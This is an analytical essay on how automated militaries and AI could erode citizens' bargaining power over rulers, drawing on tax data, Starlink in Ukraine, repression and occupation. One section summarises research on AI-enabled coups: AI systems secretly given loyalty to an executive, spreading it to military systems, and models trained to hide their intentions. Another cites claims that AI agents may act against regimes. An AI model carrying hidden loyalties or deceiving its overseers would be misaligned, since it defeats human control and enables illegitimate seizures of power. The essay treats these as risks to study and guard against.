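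The best pilots may be harder to replace. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's drone commander proposes universal Standard 10 formula for UAV crews* (2026) gives an official average of 15.2 Russian soldiers killed per crew per month in comparable units, against 30.6 in the brigade known as Magyar's Birds. Skill probably explains some of the gap, though that brigade may also have better equipment or more targets.

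Russia's experience shows that a shortage of willing specialists doesn't always force a ruler to concede much. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026), Syrskyi claimed that Russia had recruited only 14,500 people under contract for its drone units in the first months of 2026, about a fifth of its target. If Brovdi's figures are also right, Russia's drone force grew by about twice the number recruited, so much of the growth must have come from soldiers who were already serving. A government that can order its infantry to retrain as drone pilots has less need to make the job attractive.

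Rulers can also hire outsiders for this work. A new drone battalion in Ukraine's 28th Brigade takes many foreigners and requires fluent English but no combat experience. As more of the work is done on screens, governments may find it easier to recruit from abroad.

Drone warfare could also weaken Ticchi and Vindigni's explanation for why soldiers got the vote, which assumes that officers can't see how hard each man is fighting. Ukraine's drone units log their missions digitally, and a points scheme lets units exchange verified results for equipment. A government that can measure results this closely can reward them directly. It might still struggle to convince soldiers that it would pay their pensions after the war, but it would have less need to win their loyalty in order to make them fight hard.

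Skilled specialists may therefore have more leverage per person than conscripts did, but like other volunteers they would probably use it mainly to get benefits for themselves, such as higher pay, shorter tours or a promise never to be sent to the infantry. Mass conscription drew from so many households that a government could not satisfy the recruits while ignoring everyone else.

A ruler also has more reason to automate a job when the people doing it have high leverage. If 500 technicians could ground the whole drone force by walking out, he would gain more from replacing them than from replacing 500 cooks, even if the cooks were cheaper to replace. The technicians would have their best chance of winning lasting guarantees before he could replace them, and they would have to ask for more than a raise to win anything for the wider public.

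## Would the need for money and production keep the bargain alive?

In Tilly's account, rulers bargained with their subjects over money as well as men. A government with an automated military would need fewer recruits, but it would still have to buy the machines, power them and replace the ones it lost. As long as that money comes from taxing what ordinary people earn and spend, they keep some leverage even if the government doesn't need them as soldiers.

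### Paying for machines

Economists often describe conscription as a tax in kind, because the state takes people's labour and pays less than it is worth. Suppose an army has 100,000 conscripts who get €10,000 a year each and could earn €40,000 elsewhere. The treasury pays €1 billion a year, and the conscripts lose another €3 billion in earnings. Machines that did the same work for €2.5 billion a year would be cheaper for the country as a whole, but the treasury would have to spend an extra €1.5 billion. A government that already paid volunteers the full €40,000 would save €1.5 billion by buying the machines, though it might soon spend the savings on more machines if its rivals were buying more.

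Cheap drones have not made war cheap so far. These are estimates for 2025 from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets:

| Country | Military spending, in billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.1% |
| China | 336 | 1.7% |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | 2.3% |
| Ukraine | 84 | 40% |
| World | 2,887 | 2.5% |

World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row. The Russian military took a fifth of all government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country, even though Russia had turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons to hold down its costs. These totals include soldiers' pay and many other expenses that machines might save, so we can't use them to work out what an automated army would cost.

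Worldwide, the average government spent 6.9 percent of its budget on the military, so most governments need far more money for other things. But a ruler who cared only about staying in power could cut pensions and hospitals. Taxpayers' leverage over him would then depend on how much money he wanted for his own purposes, such as weapons, police and rewards for his allies.

### Where governments get their money

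OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the average mix of taxes in the organization's 38 mostly rich member countries. In 2024, their governments collected an average of 34.1 percent of GDP in taxes. The breakdown is for 2023:

| Source | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value added tax | 20.5% |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 10.8% |
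| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 2.6% |

Most personal income tax comes from wages. In all 29 countries covered by an OECD (2025) breakdown, employees' earnings were the largest source of this tax, and in 24 of them they supplied more than 60 percent of it. If that share is typically 70 percent, wages provide about 42 percent of all tax revenue through income tax and social contributions. People also pay most of the taxes on goods and services, often out of their wages. Corporate income tax brings in less than an eighth of all tax revenue.

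OECD (2025) reports that governments raised effective tax rates on labour in 2024 in response to spending pressures. In 2025, taxes and contributions on a single worker with average pay came to 35.1 percent of the cost of employing them, the highest figure since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Few rich countries have oil revenue to fall back on. In the European Union, taxes and social contributions made up 87.9 percent of government revenue in 2025, according to Eurostat data in N1's *Hrvatska u samom vrhu EU-a po rastu poreznih prihoda* (2026).

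### Adding taxpayers to the model

In the earlier model, the most a ruler would concede for recruits was the cost of his least costly alternative, which machines cut from 40 to 10. The model can set a second limit for taxes in the same way. If people won't pay willingly, the ruler can force them, find money elsewhere or do without it. If one right, such as the vote, would win him both willing recruits and willing taxpayers, he will concede at most the sum of the two limits.

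| | No automation | Only the army automated | Most work automated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most he will concede for recruits** | **40** | **10** | **10** |
| Force people to pay | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Find the money elsewhere | 70 | 90 | 5 |
| Do without the money | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| **Most he will concede for taxes** | **35** | **45** | **5** |
| **Most he will concede in total** | **75** | **55** | **15** |

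In the middle column, the ruler has to pay for his machines, so losing willing taxpayers hurts him more than before. His subjects lose 30 points of leverage as recruits and gain 10 as taxpayers. He would still grant a right that left him 30 points worse off, though he would have refused it if he had needed them only as soldiers. In the last column, he would refuse the same right because AI does most of the work and he can live off a tax on its profits, which leaves him 5 points worse off.

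The strong claim that automation would end the bargain therefore depends on the last column. If only the army were automated, the ruler would start refusing any right that cost him between 55 and 75, but people would keep more than two thirds of their leverage.

Adding the two lines may overstate people's leverage, because the same police could deal with draft evaders and tax evaders. Forcing people to pay tax may also cost less than the table assumes. Employers already send income tax to the government before workers get their pay, so workers can't refuse to hand it over, though they can still hide income, strike or work less. If AI made hidden income easy to find, the cost of forcing people to pay might fall from 45 to 10, and the total would fall to 20 without any further automation of work.

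People's leverage as taxpayers is also less equal than their leverage as recruits. A poor man and a rich man might be equally useful in a trench, but the rich man pays far more tax. In revolutionary France, the "active" citizens of 1790 were taxpayers, and the argument for including poorer men drew on their liability to fight. A government that needed money but no soldiers might bargain mainly with people who had money.

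### Partial automation

In the near future, AI is more likely to do some people's work than nearly everyone's. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the EU economy to see how this would affect public budgets. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, and wages rise too.

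Tax revenue also grows, but more slowly than the economy, because income shifts from wages to capital, which European governments tax more lightly. If governments expand public services to match what people want as they get richer, deficits grow by almost 1 percent of value added. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, deficits shrink by 1.5 percent. Voters would therefore still matter a great deal in this scenario, because they would supply much of the revenue and, through elections, help decide how much of the growth went to services.

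The result depends on who owns the machines. When Bastani and colleagues let foreigners own the new capital, budgets came under pressure even with services held fixed, because income paid abroad escaped the consumption tax and could escape the capital tax too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also raises the question of which taxes could reach profits from software and AI when the owners can be in another country. A ruler can't live off AI profits he can't tax, so the ruler of a country that imported its AI might depend on his people for longer than the ruler of the country that built it.

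*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), published by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes taxes on AI use, reports a model in which labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue dropped. This is a reason to doubt that governments will run out of money soon. It is less useful for judging workers' leverage over the government, because revenue can keep growing while the part that comes from workers becomes so small that the government could do without it.

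### When machines do most of the work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider economies in which machines can do almost everything. They show that as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, the most a government can raise by taxing labour falls toward zero as a share of output. If wages were 5 percent of output, a government that took all of them would collect, relative to output, only about a seventh of what rich countries raise now.

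They expect governments to rely on consumption taxes at first. People would still pay taxes when they bought things, but whether this gave them leverage would depend on where they got the money. Someone who lives on a government grant of €20,000 and pays back €4,000 in sales taxes costs the government €16,000 overall. A ruler who cared only about revenue would hardly mind if that person stopped spending.

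AI systems might later use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. Governments would then need to tax AI capital directly. In one simple version of their model, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. However, they ask what a government should do if it wants to benefit its people. Their results suggest there could be plenty of money to share, but they give no reason why a ruler who didn't need his people would share it.

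They also discuss giving everyone a stake in AI companies before labour loses its value, which could provide people with an income that didn't depend on annual grants. But a government can confiscate shares by changing a register, whereas it needs a person's cooperation to use his skills. Owning shares therefore protects people only if courts and voters can already restrain the government.

The companies that paid most of the taxes would gain leverage instead. Ireland gets 21.5 percent of its tax revenue from corporate income tax, much of it from a few American multinationals. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government fought the order in court for years and lost in 2024. Ireland has remained a democracy, and many Irish voters work for these companies or benefit from the taxes they pay. The case shows that a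 government may treat a few large taxpayers very carefully, even when its voters can remove it.

### Lenders and suppliers

A ruler with an automated military would still depend on the people who financed, built and ran it. They would have more leverage if withholding their money or work would hurt the ruler quickly and replacing them would take a long time.

Lenders have the oldest form of this leverage, because a state that borrows heavily for weapons needs investors who will keep lending. Germany changed its debt rules in 2025 so that military spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward its borrowing limit, and it plans to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on its military by 2029. During the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain had troops in Egypt and the pound was under pressure, the United States blocked the emergency loans Britain needed until it agreed to withdraw.

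A country that cuts off advanced chips can stop a rival from building new weapons, but the rival's existing weapons will keep working for a while. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted China's access to them since 2022. Domestic energy suppliers have less leverage, because a government can seize a power station and keep most of the staff at work. A company that runs software or a communications network can cause trouble within hours.

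In *War by Other Means*, the political scientist John Severini (2026) argues that robotic warfare is moving power from citizens to firms. One of his examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over much of the work, and the programme, which began as a $70 million contract, grew to $1.5 billion. Google's engineers could refuse to take part, much as a conscript might refuse to fight, but the programme continued because the Pentagon had another supplier.

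Severini also cites a dispute between the American defence department and the AI company Anthropic over the use of AI in autonomous weapons. The military kept using Anthropic's Claude model during its strikes on Iran, which he takes as evidence that it could not easily do without the model. The continued use also suggests that a company in open conflict with its government may be unable or unwilling to cut off the government's access at once.

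A government could take over a supplier it depended on. Severini thinks this threat is not credible, because the value of such firms lies in their ability to keep innovating and their best people would leave after a takeover. That is plausible for an AI company whose products are out of date within a year, but less so for a satellite network or a chip factory, which could remain useful for some time under new managers. Governments also have leverage over suppliers because they can ban exports, cancel contracts or refuse licences.

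### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how much an army can come to depend on one supplier. SpaceX activated the service in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukrainian units soon used it to talk to each other, send video from drones and direct artillery.

Later that year, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink to the waters around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access. Musk denied the report. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but said he would never do so. An outage of about two and a half hours that July, apparently caused by a software failure, interrupted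 communications along the whole front.

Russia depended on Starlink too. Its troops used smuggled terminals until SpaceX, working with the Ukrainian government, blocked unregistered ones in early 2026. One company could therefore affect what both armies were able to do.

Ukraine had few alternatives to Starlink. European satellite networks were much smaller, and fibre-optic cable could connect a drone to its pilot but not an army to its headquarters. Poland paid for many of the terminals, and the Pentagon contracted with SpaceX for service in 2023, which made it harder for Musk to act alone. The American military has also had to bargain with SpaceX. According to Severini, they argued during the war with Iran about which subscription tier should apply to uncrewed weapons, and each drone ended up costing twice as much.

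None of this gave ordinary Ukrainians more say over their government. Suppliers bargain for prices, legal protection and limits on how the customer uses their products, and a foreign supplier may also want something for its own government. A supplier could ask a ruler to respect his people's rights, but its position gives it no particular reason to.

The merchants of Tilly's capital-intensive path also set conditions for rulers. But Dutch regents needed their own townsmen to keep order, whereas a satellite company can be thousands of kilometres from the people its service affects. Automation could also remove the city-states' old weakness, their small populations. Singapore spends $17.4 billion a year on its military, more than Sweden does, but it still conscripts its young men. If machines could replace those conscripts, such a state's military might be limited mainly by what it could buy.

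### Do responsive states win wars?

A ruler who no longer needs his people for any particular task might still have to treat them well if states that gave their people rights did better in war. Political scientists have found some evidence that they do. David Lake counted 26 wars between democracies and autocracies since 1816, of which the democracies won 21. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, compared with about 60 percent for other states. Democracies also won more often than other states when attacked.

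Reiter and Stam gave two main reasons why democracies tend to win wars. Elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because they fear losing office if they lose, and soldiers from democracies show more initiative. Reiter and Stam did not find that democracies won by putting more of their economies into the war.

Critics think the democratic advantage is small or doesn't exist. Michael Desch argued that many of these wars were mismatches that the democracy would have won under any government, and that others, such as the Second World War, were victories for mixed alliances. When Alexander Downes reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data in 2009, counting draws and separating the states that started a war from those that joined later, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. There are too few major wars to settle the question, and a few cases, such as Israel's victories, can affect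 the result.

The evidence on borrowing is similar. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England could borrow much more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop the crown from cheating its creditors. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Kenneth Schultz and Weingast later argued that this ability to borrow helped Britain outlast France, a larger country. David Stasavage replied that Parliament alone was not enough, since lenders had most confidence when the Whigs, whose supporters included many creditors, were in power. In a 2005 study of developing countries, Sebastian Saiegh found that democracies paid no lower interest than dictatorships and were more likely to reschedule their debts.

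Even if democracies have these advantages, only some would survive automation. Elected leaders would still have reason to avoid wars they might lose, but soldiers' initiative would matter little in an army of machines. To borrow cheaply, a ruler must convince lenders that he will repay them, but he can do that without giving everyone the vote. In the England that North and Weingast studied, no women and only a minority of men could vote. Competition for credit might therefore protect courts and a parliament of investors while doing little for everyone else.

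### When people add little to output

Spending on people now helps a state compete, because healthy and educated workers produce more. Suppose state A spends 200 on schools, health care and other services, and state B spends 100. Each collects 40 percent of its output in taxes and spends the revenue left after paying for these services on its military.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on people | 200 | 100 |
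| Output today | 1,000 | 600 |
| **Left for the military today** | **200** | **140** |
| Output when machines do the work | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Left for the military then** | **600** | **700** |

Today, the extra 100 that A spends on its people raises 160 in taxes, so the spending pays for itself. Once machines do the work, the same spending adds nothing to output, and B can afford a military budget about 17 percent larger than A's. Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument about military competition to economic development.

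A's disadvantage might become trivial if both economies grew enough. With output of 20,000 in both states, A could spend the same 200 on its people and have a military budget only about 1 percent smaller than B's. But people usually want more when their country gets richer, and Bastani and colleagues assume this in their main scenario. If both states increased their spending on people tenfold along with output, B's advantage would return to 17 percent.

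A smaller military budget doesn't always mean defeat. Since 1945, states have seldom disappeared through conquest, and nuclear weapons can deter a much richer enemy. Alliances help too. NATO's 32 members account for 55 percent of the world's military spending, so a small member doesn't have to match a large rival alone. The pressure to cut spending on people who add nothing to defence would be strongest in a country fighting for survival without reliable allies.

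## Could a state hold people and territory with machines alone?

Rulers need armed people to fight other states and to control their own populations. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to control the population by force, and some of the most pessimistic predictions about automated armies concern machines that would never refuse.

### How states disarmed civilians

Around 1600, many ordinary men in Europe owned weapons, and great lords kept armed followers and fortified houses. Tilly's 1990 book describes how states gradually disarmed both groups over the following centuries. Officials seized weapons after rebellions, banned duels, took control of arms production, licensed private guns and restricted public displays of armed force. Meanwhile, states built up their own arsenals, until it seemed normal for armed police to face unarmed crowds. Tilly considered the United States, where civilians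 kept their guns, an exception among Western countries.

He also concluded that dissidents could hardly seize a Western state any longer without active help from some part of its armed forces.

Smith's claim that guns gave ordinary people power fits badly with this history, because the vote spread across Europe mostly after civilians had lost any real chance of beating an army. Crowds that won concessions relied on the disruption they could cause and on doubts about whether the troops would obey. An automated army could remove those doubts, because it would have no soldiers for dissidents to win over.

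### Soldiers who refuse

On 26 February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd. They mutinied the next morning, other regiments joined them, and Nicholas II abdicated within the week. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched while thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready to stop them. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. The local commanders got no clear order from Berlin and pulled their forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

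A soldier may refuse an order because he has friends in the crowd, or because he fears a trial if the regime falls. He also watches what other soldiers do. A ruler can't be sure in advance how many will obey, so he may decide not to give the order, which means soldiers can restrain him without disobeying.

Rulers have found ways around troops' reluctance to suppress protests. When Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors removed him and brought in units from several regions. Those units killed hundreds of people or more. Bahrain's Sunni royal family had recruited many of its police from Sunnis abroad, and few of them deserted when the mostly Shia opposition rose up in 2011.

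The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow governments or liberate territory (Harvard Gazette, *why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*, 2019). In 2008, they reported that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. According to Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of their later book, 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections in the security forces. That figure is provisional because Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* has had an erratum since 2026.

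Soldiers are more likely to defect when their ruler already seems to be losing, so defection is partly a result of a campaign's success. The data also leave out movements that police crushed before they grew large. Still, soldiers defected often enough for rulers to worry about it.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since then. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns in the previous decade had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. No government had robot soldiers in those years, so either rulers were already getting better at surviving protest or protesters were becoming less effective.

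### Coups without soldiers

A leader who wants to seize power illegally also needs people to obey him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a risk assessment by the research organization Forethought, says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced those soldiers, one person might be able to stage a coup without persuading anyone.

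The simplest route is a flawed chain of command. A head of state, as commander-in-chief, could insist that military robots obey him. Their designers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without deciding which takes priority, and the army might deploy them in a crisis before anyone had settled the question.

The danger could also come from the company that built the robots. An executive could give an AI system a hidden loyalty to himself and have it pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped design, including military ones. Hackers could also take over weapons that had no hidden loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a foreign enemy would find this especially attractive, since a successful cyberattack could let it take control of the weapons rather than only disable them.

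A conspirator would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. A state could therefore face this danger while most of its soldiers were still human.

But the scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and most also assume the military has deployed it widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 Forethought considered those deceptions basic and easy to discover. The scenarios show how such a coup could happen, but there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how likely one is.

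Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the systems refuse illegal orders. A machine that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a soldier in one respect, because a general could not frighten it or promise it a promotion. But this would work only as long as nobody could change the software. It would also do little for people who live under bad laws. The Petrograd mutineers broke the law by refusing to keep firing, which a law-abiding robot would not have done.

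*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that these states won't be able to align AI agents reliably or punish them, and that the agents may act against the regime. It also argues that automation will leave the regime with more citizens who are resentful and out of work.

A ruler who feared his own machines might well keep more human soldiers or use weapons that a person has to steer. But unreliable machines wouldn't necessarily protect his subjects. Soldiers tend to refuse when an order seems monstrous or the regime seems doomed, while a faulty robot might keep shooting after being ordered to stop.

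### If rulers no longer fear a revolution

Since 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that Western elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Their reasoning resembles Ticchi and Vindigni's account, with crowds in place of soldiers. Crowds can threaten an elite only occasionally, such as in a depression or after a lost war, so they can't trust it to keep a promise of cheap bread once the danger passes. The elite therefore grants the vote if repression would do too much damage.

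Automation could reduce an elite's expected loss from repression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite would lose 100 in a revolution and 30 by granting the vote. With repression, it would lose 10 in money and damage, and if the security forces refuse to repress, the revolution succeeds. The elite's expected loss from repression is then 10 plus 100 times the chance of refusal.

| Chance that the forces refuse | Expected cost of repression | What the elite does |
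|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | Grants the vote |
| 25% | 35 | Grants the vote |
| 15% | 25 | Represses |
| 2% | 12 | Represses |

The elite switches to repression when the chance of refusal falls below 20 percent, so people could lose the vote even if the machines were not perfectly obedient. But a ruler with a few very loyal regiments may already face a chance of refusal below 20 percent. For him, machines would only lower the maximum cost of the smaller favours he was willing to grant, from 25 to 12.

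Some evidence suggests that elites did respond to fear of revolt. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in other countries. Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain Britain's reforms differently. They argue that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public works such as sewers instead of favours for a few. If they are right, fear of revolt was a less important reason for reform, and easier repression would do less to prevent it.

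Political scientist Xu Xu's study of China tests more directly what happens when repression becomes easier. As a national digital surveillance project reached counties, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. This fits the theory, though the study concerns benefits granted by a dictatorship, not the right to vote.

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, also thinks democracy arose partly because large populations became hard to coerce and comparatively cheap to govern by consent. He expects automated forces to reverse this, though he calls the argument highly speculative. In slides for a talk, *Democracy and Robots*, he makes an exception for knowledge work, because a government can't easily force people to have good ideas and has to reward them instead. That would protect scientists and programmers until AI could replace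 them.

### Could robots occupy a country?

Gartzke applies the same reasoning to conquest. Bombers and submarines are little use for controlling crowds, so occupying a country has always required many people on the ground. He thinks the expense of keeping them there helped end European colonialism and made it more attractive to leave governing to local dictators. If cheap ground robots could patrol the streets, a rich state might again find it worthwhile to take territory for its resources or to keep rivals out. In his slides, Gartzke calls this a possible "second colonial era".

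American planners have often assumed that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so this ratio implies a force of 500,000, but American troop numbers there peaked at around 170,000. By the same ratio, 125,000 people would have been enough if robots had done three quarters of the work. But Jeffrey Friedman studied 171 counterinsurgency campaigns and found no reliable threshold for the ratio of troops to inhabitants. Larger forces did somewhat better on average, but many still lost.

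Several readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* doubt that any number of robots would be enough. One argued that the hardest part of an occupation is convincing the conquered people that the new government is legitimate, and that robots would be no better at this than riflemen. Without people's cooperation, he wrote, a conqueror can get very little out of a modern economy.

Research on earlier machines gives him some support. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states with more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. They argue that soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles learn less from the locals than soldiers who walk among them and buy food from them. A mechanized army therefore can't easily tell insurgents from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them towards the insurgents. A robot patrol could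 be even worse at telling them apart, unless it got the information some other way.

Part of Gartzke's argument also suggests that an occupation by robots would eventually harm the occupier's own people. Insurgents gain little by destroying machines that the occupier can replace, so they would hide in cities, prolong the war and attack the occupier's civilians at home. They might expect these attacks to force a withdrawal, because a state that sends only machines hasn't shown that it is willing to suffer for the territory. The United States announced its withdrawal from Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in the battle of Mogadishu in 1993.

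### Surveillance instead of cooperation

An occupier, or a dictator at home, could use AI to get some of the information that people refuse to provide. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Software could now do much of the listening and filing those people did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an advanced enough state could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

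Martin Beraja and several co-authors found early evidence of this in China. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and places that bought more of it had less unrest afterwards. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems from different kinds of regime, concludes that the features that support authoritarian rule don't depend on highly accurate AI. Someone who thinks a camera will recognize him may stay home from a protest even if it wouldn't. Mistakes matter more in a war, though, because an army that kills the wrong man may turn his relatives into insurgents.

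So far, intensive surveillance has also required many people. After 2016, China filled Xinjiang with cameras and checkpoints and detained perhaps a million people or more, mostly Uyghurs. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs the region advertised in a single year. Automation could eventually take over many of these jobs. But Xinjiang is already evidence against the claim that a government must persuade a hostile population to control it, because Beijing prevented a revolt without needing many Uyghurs to consider its rule legitimate.

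A government gets less from people who fear it than from people who cooperate willingly. Frightened people may pay taxes and pick cotton, but they have little reason to start companies or report a fault that nobody else has noticed. How much a ruler would lose by relying on fear depends on how much he needs the inhabitants to do.

### When the ruler wants only the land

Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggested that a ruler with robots might want a country's mines and care little about its people. The reader who had stressed legitimacy replied that robots couldn't secure the mines either, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. A third reader called this willingness "a crux parameter".

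Insurgents can cause serious trouble for a government that mainly wants resources, as they did in Nigeria. Militants in the Niger Delta attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers in the 2000s, sharply cutting the country's oil output. In 2009, the government offered an amnesty and monthly payments to those who gave up their weapons, but the money went mostly to the militants themselves. Robots could also guard a compact mine or an offshore platform much more easily than thousands of kilometres of pipeline.

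The argument about legitimacy largely fails if the ruler is ruthless enough. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Britain burned Boer farms and moved civilians into camps to stop them from helping the guerrillas. About 28,000 Boers, most of them children, died in the camps, as did at least 14,000 Black Africans, and the Boers surrendered. In September 2023, Azerbaijan, which had used drones heavily in a war three years earlier, took over the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh after a nine-month blockade and a one-day offensive. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within about a week. Azerbaijan denied forcing them out, but it did not have to govern them once they had left.

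Human soldiers can't be relied on to refuse to take part in mass killing. In 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse any man who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first. Soldiers have been more likely to refuse to shoot compatriots than people they regarded as outsiders. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore remove a stronger restraint on killing at home than abroad.

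A state can also win some wars without occupying anything. Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* wrote that an attacker may be satisfied with destroying a rival's air defences and weapons factories, in which case it doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### Cheap drones in other hands

People outside government will also have these weapons. A person can build a small attack drone from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars. If many citizens did this, they might regain some of the ability to fight that states had taken from them.

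Gartzke mentions Israel's remotely controlled border defences as an early example of automated patrols. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used cheap drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border. Its fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people. The border had few soldiers behind it, so it was very vulnerable once the machines stopped working.

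In Myanmar, drones gave rebels an early advantage that lasted only until the army copied their methods. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups made drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts. In late 2023, an alliance of ethnic armed groups used large numbers of them in an offensive that captured many towns and bases. Although the army had aircraft and its opponents had almost none, it began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024. It also acquired more drones and jamming equipment, and retook several towns in 2025.

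Governments can also restrict imports of motors and chips, jam radio links, and buy better drones than a rebel group can make. Autonomy could help rebels, because jamming doesn't stop a drone that has no radio link to a pilot. But autonomy would also help the government's drones find the rebels.

Even if rebels kept up, the public might not gain much. Unarmed movements put pressure on a ruler by bringing out huge numbers of people, whereas a drone campaign may need only a few dozen skilled people. Rebel leaders would then have less reason to consider what everyone else wanted. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein studied armed groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru and found that those funded by outside support or natural resources tended to treat civilians worse than those that relied on civilians.
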